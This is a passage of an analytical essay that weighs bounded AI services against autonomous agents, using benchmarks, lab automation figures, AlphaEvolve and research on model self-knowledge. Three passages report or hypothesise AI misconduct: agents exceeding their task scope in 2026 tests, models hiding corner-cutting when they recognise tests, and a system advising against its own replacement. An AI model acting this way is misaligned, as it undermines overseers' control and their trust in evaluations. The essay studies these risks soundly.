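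The rise in horizons shows that models can now complete much larger bounded tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program to check the answer, so they are close to what Drexler means by a service. His view would be hard to defend if models had stalled on long tasks of this kind, and they haven't. But the agent view also predicts the rise, and the test leaves out the decisions on which the two views disagree, such as which task is worth doing.

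### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that clients paid for, from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, including animations, architectural plans, data analysis and audio editing. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was about $633. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

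When the benchmark launched in 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. The most common reason for failure was poor quality, followed by incomplete work. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed 38 projects, or 15.8 per cent.

Some of the improvement may come from how the testers ran the models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes better software tools, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $150 for Fable 5, compared with the original limit of $30. The testers also added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. Drexler has long recommended such separate critics. But here no person chooses between the worker and the critic, so this is also a small example of software managing software.

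A simple calculation shows how far 15.8 per cent is from replacing freelancers. Suppose that a client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. If the AI is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, the attempt saves on average

0.158 × $633 ≈ $100.

It is therefore worthwhile only if the computing and the time spent checking the result together cost less than $100. Checking can be slow. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, and a reviewer had to open the 3D model to discover that it was crude and didn't match the picture.

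The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer, so the length of the work doesn't explain these failures. The models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. Being able to work for longer would not fix this, so an employer can't assume that a model with a long time horizon in software will manage a short job in another field.

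Results were similar on GDPx, a newer test of longer office and technical work. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced the test in November 2026, with tasks in 11 fields and an eight-hour limit per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks. Safety filters lowered some models' scores, but every model scored zero in law.

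Both benchmarks leave important decisions to people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, so somebody has already decided what to make and written it down. This division of work is consistent with the services view, but the test can't show whether an agent would do better or worse if it also made those decisions.

### Automated research in the laboratories

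AI companies have more reason than most to automate their own research, and they can use their newest models to do it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

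People also still did part of the intern's work. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. Suppose exactly half of successful six-hour tasks need no help, and the need for help arises at a steady rate. Then only about one in a hundred successful 40-hour tasks would need no help (0.5^(40/6) ≈ 0.01). The rate may not be steady in practice, but the calculation shows why success on tasks lasting a few hours is weak evidence that agents could complete a research programme without help.

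Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from later OpenAI data and similar Google data that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the projected horizons three or four times longer than his estimates. Naam's OpenAI figure is only a rough estimate because it includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

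Anthropic instead reports the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which is level AL4 on the company's own scale. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If accurate, this rise is the best evidence in the laboratories' figures that automatic decisions are replacing human ones.

Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. An AI judge tested for the Remote Labor Index ranked models in nearly the right order but overestimated the success of the two newest ones it assessed by factors of about 2.3 and 2.9. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's ratings contain a similar error, but correcting one of that size would reduce the 26 per cent figure to around 10. The increase since February could still be real. People could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing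 Claude's ratings.

METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use. Staff told METR that AI still advanced research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

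If a company doubles its pace while people direct most of the work, that is good evidence for Drexler's view that AI can speed up AI research without an autonomous researcher. But outsiders can't properly check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

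Agents may also be starting to choose the next task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 441* how he set research agents to work before a hike and returned to reports that would each have taken him perhaps a week. He chose the questions himself, so each report was a bounded service. But he expected his next step to be "lieutenant agents" that would hand out work while he slept. Drexler's description still fits if the lieutenants only divide up questions Clark has chosen, but not if they choose the questions themselves.

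### AlphaEvolve

Some useful discoveries have come from a system with very little autonomy of its own. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It improves computer programs through repeated proposals and tests, and it works in four steps:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that gives any version a score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects earlier versions from a database and shows them to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
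3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions in the database, which favours high scores but also keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. It then returns to the second step.

A useless proposal from the language model does little harm, because the evaluator will give it a low score. The model also needs no memory of the project and no goal of its own, because the database stores the progress and the evaluator represents the goal.

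One result concerned multiplying two grids of numbers, called matrices, with four rows and four columns. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that does it in 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, which take five rounds, the new method needs

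(48 ÷ 49)⁵ ≈ 0.90

times as many multiplications as Strassen's, a saving of about 10 per cent.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. A rule it found for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

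These results count against the claim that valuable research requires a system with lasting goals. They also support part of Gwern's argument, because AlphaEvolve works by choosing what to test next, and it would be far slower if a person had to approve each proposal. People choose the problem and the evaluator before the search, and decide afterward whether to use the result.

The method depends on a good evaluator. A program can count multiplications in seconds, but no program can reliably score a new theory of inflation or a proposed change to a company's strategy. An agent would have the same difficulty, because it would also need to judge its own progress.

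### Porting Bun to Rust

Engineering projects are harder to classify. In July 2026 one engineer directed about 50 AI workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. A workflow is a series of steps that AI carries out, such as translating a file, testing it and fixing errors. Anthropic owns Bun, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the result.

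A port directed in this way divides the decisions roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the services view may claim | What the agent view may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to port, and to which language | People | The lasting goal belongs to people | People make this decision once |
| What the new program must do | People, through the existing program and its tests | The standard comes from outside the AI | The AI needs no further instructions |
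| Which workflows to run | The engineer | A person assigns each bounded job | Software could soon assign them |
| How to translate each part | Automatic | This is a service, like translating a contract | Nearly all the detailed choices are automatic |
| How to fix errors | Automatic | Tests limit what the AI can get away with | The AI corrects itself without help |
| Whether to release the result | People | People can refuse it | Approval may become a formality |

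AI makes most of the decisions in the port, but people still make most of the important ones. At ten decisions for each workflow, the engineer would make 500, while translating a large program involves many thousands of small choices. But a wrong choice of language would waste the whole project, whereas a badly translated function might take minutes to fix. Someone who says that AI did the port and someone who says that an engineer did it with AI could therefore agree on all the facts.

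A port is also unusually well suited to automation, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Bun's tests mostly run JavaScript, so they can check either version. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors that Zig leaves to the programmer. Designing a new product offers fewer of these checks, because there is no existing program to compare it with.

To choose between the two readings, researchers would need a record of every time the engineer stepped in and what would have happened otherwise. This record would support the agent view if the workflows usually recovered by themselves, and the services view if they often kept going in the wrong direction until the engineer noticed, even if this took only a few hours of the engineer's time.

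### Tasks, jobs and research programmes

Tasks, jobs and research programmes are different things to replace. A task has a defined result, such as a summary of a claim. A job combines many tasks with responsibility for deciding which matter on a given day. A research programme may last for decades, and the people running it change their questions as they learn.

The best evidence is about individual tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found mostly broad, gradual improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. But in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) caution that even high scores on tests such as the Remote Labor Index would not imply that AI can automate whole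 professions, because the tasks in these tests are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Doing more tasks may also produce few extra finished products. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster and everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30 per cent when coding was originally about 36 per cent of the work:

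1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3.

The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing code and talking to users. Some of the additional code may also have had little value. If the first explanation is right, a firm has a reason to automate the remaining work, as Gwern would expect. But the downloads suggest that people have only so much use for new software, a limit that agents can't remove so easily.

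Firms can also eliminate jobs without fully automating them, as in the tax adviser example, so they don't need an artificial employee with a continuing role. Demand can also change instead of disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This doesn't show that AI made the projects larger, since clients may be using it for bigger ones.

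METR's newer tests are the most relevant to research programmes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI research requires are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker where the work required judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

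Choosing a good test is like choosing a research question, because nobody can check the choice automatically and it may take months to prove right or wrong. For now, people keep these decisions at least partly because models make them badly. The services view predicts that people will keep them, but Drexler's reason was that people could do so even when the models were excellent. Events in 2025 and 2026 have not yet tested that claim.

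### When agents go outside the task

Drexler also predicts that AI systems will stay bounded if their tasks are bounded. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says these tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals", such as the self-preservation and pursuit of resources that Bostrom expected.

In several tests during 2026, however, agents with bounded tasks acted outside the scope that their testers had set. These tests show that limiting an agent's task doesn't limit the actions it will take to complete it. If breaking into another computer is the quickest way to get the answer, an instruction to finish quickly and with few resources may even encourage the agent to do so. This doesn't refute Drexler's claim, since an agent can break a rule to finish its current task without having any goals beyond that task.

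Drexler's case for safety therefore depends on limits that hold regardless of what the system does, such as restricted network access, separate monitors and permissions that expire. He already recommends such constraints, but they cost money and can slow the work, so a fair comparison between services and agents has to include the expense and any delay.

### A comparison at equal cost

The most useful measurement would be how much acceptable work each arrangement produces for the same total cost. Researchers could test three arrangements on the same projects with the same model. In the first, one agent controls the whole project. In the second, separate planners, workers and critics have fixed roles, and no person intervenes. The third adds people who choose among the plans and can stop the work. Comparing the first two would show whether a single agent works better than a set of services,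 and comparing the last two would show whether human direction is worth its cost.

Suppose each group has $20,000. An unattended attempt costs $100, so the unattended group can run 200 projects. If reviewers accept 16 per cent of the results, it produces 32 acceptable projects. Human direction adds two hours at $50 an hour, which doubles the cost and halves the number of projects to 100. If reviewers accept 40 per cent of those, the directed group produces 40. The unattended group would produce more once its acceptance rate passed 20 per cent, even though each attempt would still be only about half as likely to succeed as a directed one.

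The cost should include damage. If one unattended run in a thousand caused $50,000 of harm, that would add an average of $50 to each run, bringing its cost to $150, and the same money would buy only about 21 acceptable pieces. Rare disasters are hard to measure in a small trial, so the researchers would also need records from companies and insurers.

The projects should last from a day to at least several months, and some should have goals that need to change along the way, since a short project with a fixed brief gives an agent little chance to use its freedom. Reviewers should not know which group produced the work. The researchers should repeat the trial with new models on comparable projects. If unattended work catches up on short projects but human direction keeps its advantage on long ones, Drexler's division of labour will have held up on the projects that matter most to his argument.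 If the advantage disappears on long projects too, firms that keep people in charge will be paying for safety or accountability rather than better work.

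## Does replacing intellectual work take a system that models itself?

Part of a manager's job is knowing which work the software does well. If a firm replaced its managers too, something would still have to supply that knowledge. A program that held this knowledge about its own work would have a simple self-model. Self-models come in at least four grades, illustrated here by a program that assesses insurance claims.

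| Grade | What the program has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Information about which tasks it does well | It passes shipping claims to a person |
| Situation | Information about what it is and where it is running | It distinguishes real payments from a trial run |
| Internal states | Information about what is happening inside its own network | It reports that an irrelevant idea is affecting its answer |
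| Lasting self | A stake in its own future | It argues against a cheaper replacement |

The claim that intellectual work takes self-models can mean that they are useful, that they arise in training without anyone intending them to, or that the work requires them. Calculators, for example, are useful in accountancy without being required. To show that a system requires a self-model, researchers would have to remove it and find that nothing outside the system makes up for the loss.

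### Choosing which jobs to accept

Suppose a firm offers a program a stream of jobs. The program has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at half of them and a 10 per cent chance at the other half. Success earns 1 and failure costs 1, so a job with a chance p of success is worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A promising job earns 0.8 on average, and an unpromising one loses 0.8. Half the jobs offered are promising, so a program that takes every job earns nothing on average. A program that takes only the promising ones earns 0.4 per job offered.

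A person or a few lines of ordinary code could make this choice for the program by keeping a record of past results and passing on only the promising jobs, and the firm would earn the same 0.4. If jobs come in recognisable kinds, three trial jobs of one kind are enough to classify it correctly about 97 per cent of the time by going with the majority of the results (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1).

Earning 0.4 therefore requires the information, but that information can be stored outside the program. On a broad definition, the program and the dispatcher together form a system that models itself, but this definition makes the claim much less interesting, because a firm with good records would also meet it.

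A dispatcher does worse when jobs look alike from outside and the program can handle only some of them. If it classifies a job correctly with a probability of q, the firm earns

0.4 × (2q − 1)

per job offered, which is only 0.2 when q is 0.75. A program with private knowledge of its own abilities could then do better than the dispatcher.

### Do language models know what they can do?

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a language model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They had a 52-billion-parameter model answer many trivia questions 30 times each, then trained it to predict from the question alone how likely it was to be right. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher predicted probability than one it can't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and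 a perfect ordering scores 1.

The model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions. It scored lower on some kinds of task that it hadn't been trained to forecast, with 0.687 for short Python programs and 0.606 for completing stories. Training on those tasks raised the scores to 0.881 and 0.853.

Such forecasts may show only that some questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of equal size, A and B, that had been trained on different text, and taught each to forecast its own successes and the other's. For A's successes, both models scored 0.863. For B's, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. B seems to have had a little information about itself that A lacked, but A, trained on B's past results, forecast B's successes nearly as well. This is close to a direct test of the dispatcher and suggests that it would lose little.

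Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*) tested newer models that had no special training in forecasting on a task much like the job-selection example. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one, and ran 512 such series. A model that accepted a contract found out whether it had succeeded before it saw the next. On average, a model with perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract offered, and a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing.

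Every model was overconfident and remained so after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of those offered and its profits had risen, although it was no better at telling which contracts it could do.

To see how that is possible, suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 90 per cent on contracts it can do and 70 per cent on those it can't. It ranks the contracts perfectly, but both estimates are above the break-even point of 50 per cent, so it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it turned down anything below 80 per cent, it would earn the full 50 cents. A higher threshold alone can therefore make the model's existing knowledge profitable, and a dispatcher could set that threshold.

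Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated forecasts, so better self-knowledge would have earned them more. This is good evidence that self-knowledge is useful, but it also counts against the claim that intellectual work requires accurate self-knowledge, since these models could do a good deal of programming while misjudging their abilities. On 499 longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason at length forecast no better than the others. In the contract experiment, the researchers had to switch that reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its forecast, so the results may understate what reasoning models can do given time to think.

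### Robots that model their bodies

Robots allow a more direct comparison, because engineers can run the same machine with and without a self-model. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that began with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then produced 15 simulated bodies that might explain the tilt, and chose the next movement for which the simulations' predictions differed most. After 16 movements, the robot used the most accurate simulation to plan a way of walking. When it lost the lower part of one leg, it repeated the process, detected the shorter leg and developed a new gait.

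Choosing informative movements helped. The robot worked out the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. After the damage, its estimate of the shortened leg's length was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6. But all three versions built self-models, so the comparison couldn't show whether the robot needed one.

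In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) came closer to testing this with a six-legged robot. Their method keeps a simulation of the undamaged body and never diagnoses the fault. It learns which gaits perform as the simulation predicts and looks for the fastest among them. They compared it with other methods, including a version of Bongard's and a local search that had no simulation and tried changes on the real robot.

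After about 25 trials on the damaged robot, the gaits from the new method were at least 1.4 times as fast as those from the other methods. Bongard's method found no working gaits, partly because movements that worked in its simulation failed on the real robot. The local search did better when it had the same 20 minutes instead of the same number of trials, and for a missing hind leg the new method's gaits were then only 1.1 times as fast. With five runs of each method, the experiment could easily have missed small differences, but it suggests that the robot could sometimes manage without a self-model, given time for more trials.

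Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, cut the typical recovery time to 66 seconds. Beforehand, a program simulated millions of movements and stored about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds. After an injury, the robot tried the most promising gait, revised its predictions for similar ones, and repeated this until it found one that worked well enough. It typically needed eight trials, and it never identified what had broken. A standard search without the stored gaits found none that worked. To recover this fast, the robot apparently needed information about its abilities, but not an accurate model of its damaged body.

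*On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu et al., 2022) found that a self-model's usefulness to a robot rises linearly with the robot's complexity, partly because predictions can replace physical tests. Software may benefit less from this, because it can often try something and check the result within seconds. A self-model should help intellectual work most where a failed attempt is slow, expensive or hard to undo.

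### Knowing the situation

Giving a system information about its situation can prevent serious mistakes. An assistant that edits customer records needs information on which tools it has and whether it is working on the live database or a practice copy. The surrounding program can simply supply this, as an employer does for a new member of staff.

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models can work out or recall about themselves. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) says the dataset's tasks include asking models to report facts about their training and recognise text they wrote. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a task that instructs an AI to answer in German and anyone else in English. It also reports that Claude 3 Opus, when asked to describe its situation, inferred that it was part of a study of AI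 self-awareness, although the prompt hadn't said so.

Answering in German is weak evidence that self-models arise without being trained, since developers train models to say that they are AI. The ability to distinguish a test from real use is better evidence, because developers have little reason to teach it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reproduces a question in which the model sees a request for a lecture on a project-planning technique and has to say whether it more likely comes from testing or deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability follows a predictable trend as models get larger. However, the measurement is sensitive to input format, since one model, GPT-OSS-20B, appeared considerably more aware with the default format than with two alternatives.

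Recognising tests adds little to most intellectual work, since a good translation of a contract is the same in a test as in an office. But it can make tests less informative. If a model cuts corners on 10 per cent of jobs, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests, testers will see it cut corners only 2 per cent of the time. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which has 1,200 questions on telling training, testing and deployment apart, warns that a model with this skill could hide behaviour that would appear only in real use.

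### Reporting an inserted concept

A model's account of its own thinking may only imitate how people describe theirs, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the one while adding two numbers. To test such reports, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) therefore inserted known concepts into models' internal activations.

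The experiment used activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded them just before a model responded to a request to talk about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted their average for other words:

v = h(bread) − average of h(other words).

The difference v represents the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that a thought might be inserted, added a multiple of v to its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

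At the best strength and layer of the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly identified the inserted concept about 20 per cent of the time. With nothing inserted, the publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which is far below 20. Inserting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more yeses, so the insertions weren't just making the model more likely to say yes. The model did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Only 2 of 50 answers then suggested introspection.

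*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with large open models. The models could detect that something odd had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was, and their guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". They may therefore be registering that something is unusual rather than observing the content of their own thoughts.

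Lindsey found no net success at detecting inserted concepts in models that had only learned to predict text. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also attribute the ability largely to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training presumably didn't include practice at this task, so the ability seems to have arisen as a side effect. Developers can also train it directly, as *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) did with a 7-billion-parameter model.

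Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a use for introspection. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to claim the word as its own if Lindsey had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations, so it was evidently checking the word against a trace of what it had been about to say. An agent could use a check like this to notice that someone has tampered with its record, but the program that runs the agent can do this more reliably by keeping a separate copy of everything the model wrote.

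Opus 4.1 did useful work even though it failed to detect about four in five inserted concepts, so that work can't have depended on detecting them reliably. The model may be better at monitoring states that arise naturally, but this experiment didn't measure that.

### A network that predicts itself

Modelling internal states might also help during training. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. Training reduced

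w₁ × (classification error) + w₂ × (average of (â − a)²),

where a is an activation, â is the network's prediction of it, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each task.

The networks became simpler by two measures: their final connection strengths were less spread out, and they had fewer effective parameters. Their accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, though it rose a little for film reviews. Some of the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly when training put too much emphasis on self-prediction.

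A network can reduce its self-prediction error by becoming easier to predict. If an activation alternates between 0 and 10, a constant guess of 5 has a squared error of 25. If training narrows the range to between 4 and 6, the same guess has a squared error of at most 1. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such a network could also be easier for others to predict, which would help in cooperative work.

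Engineers have more direct ways to keep networks simple, such as penalising large connection strengths. A comparison with networks trained that way would show whether self-prediction adds anything. The result also doesn't show whether networks develop self-models on their own, because the training explicitly required one.

### A stake in the future

A system can forecast its errors, recognise a test and report an inserted concept without having any interest in what happens to it. Such an interest would make it worse at some work. Suppose a firm asks its AI system whether to replace that system with a new one. The current system produces work worth 100 a month, and the new one would produce 120. If the current system considers only the work, it will recommend the replacement. But if it adds 30 for its own survival, it will score itself at 130 and recommend against the replacement, and the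 firm will lose 20 a month by following that advice.

People with a stake in their work often take more care over it because they want to keep their jobs and reputations. Developers can reward a system directly for careful work, without giving it a job or reputation to protect. Long projects need continuity, but records can provide it, as in the Moon project. If having a lasting goal also gave a system a stake in its own future, that would be a reason to expect such systems, but it wouldn't show that the work requires them.

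### Taking the self-model away

The studies of language models show that self-knowledge is useful and suggest that some of it develops without anyone aiming for it. They don't show that intellectual work requires a self-model, because none of them removes the self-model and measures the effect on a whole project. The robot studies come closer, but a walking robot has few alternatives to information about its own movements, whereas an office can use written records in place of a self-model.

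To test the requirement, researchers could start with an agent that already completes long projects. They would find and remove the internal patterns that encode forecasts of its own success, and delete any notes about its abilities from its instructions. It would be hard to remove self-knowledge without also removing knowledge of the task, since Kadavath's two models show how much these overlap. To check that they had removed only self-knowledge, researchers would test whether the altered agent could still forecast another model's results and do as well as before on single jobs that someone else chose for it.

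Each version of the agent would receive the same budget and the same list of possible projects, and would have to decide which to attempt. The numbers of acceptable projects might look like this:

| Version of the agent | Acceptable projects |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40 |
| Unrelated patterns removed | 39 |
| Self-knowledge removed | 25 |
| Self-knowledge removed, with a dispatcher that has past records | 38 |

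With these invented figures, the information would add about 15 projects, and a source outside the agent could supply nearly all of that gain. If the dispatcher raised the total only from 25 to 26, the case for a self-model inside the agent would be much stronger. Some projects should be of kinds the dispatcher has never seen, because its records would help least with those.

A simpler experiment could test whether long projects need a lasting self. Every week, researchers would replace the agent with a different model of similar ability and hand over only the project's records. They would then compare the results with those of an agent that stayed throughout. If the projects with replacements did worse, they should first try improving the records, since a poor handover also sets back a project when a human employee leaves.
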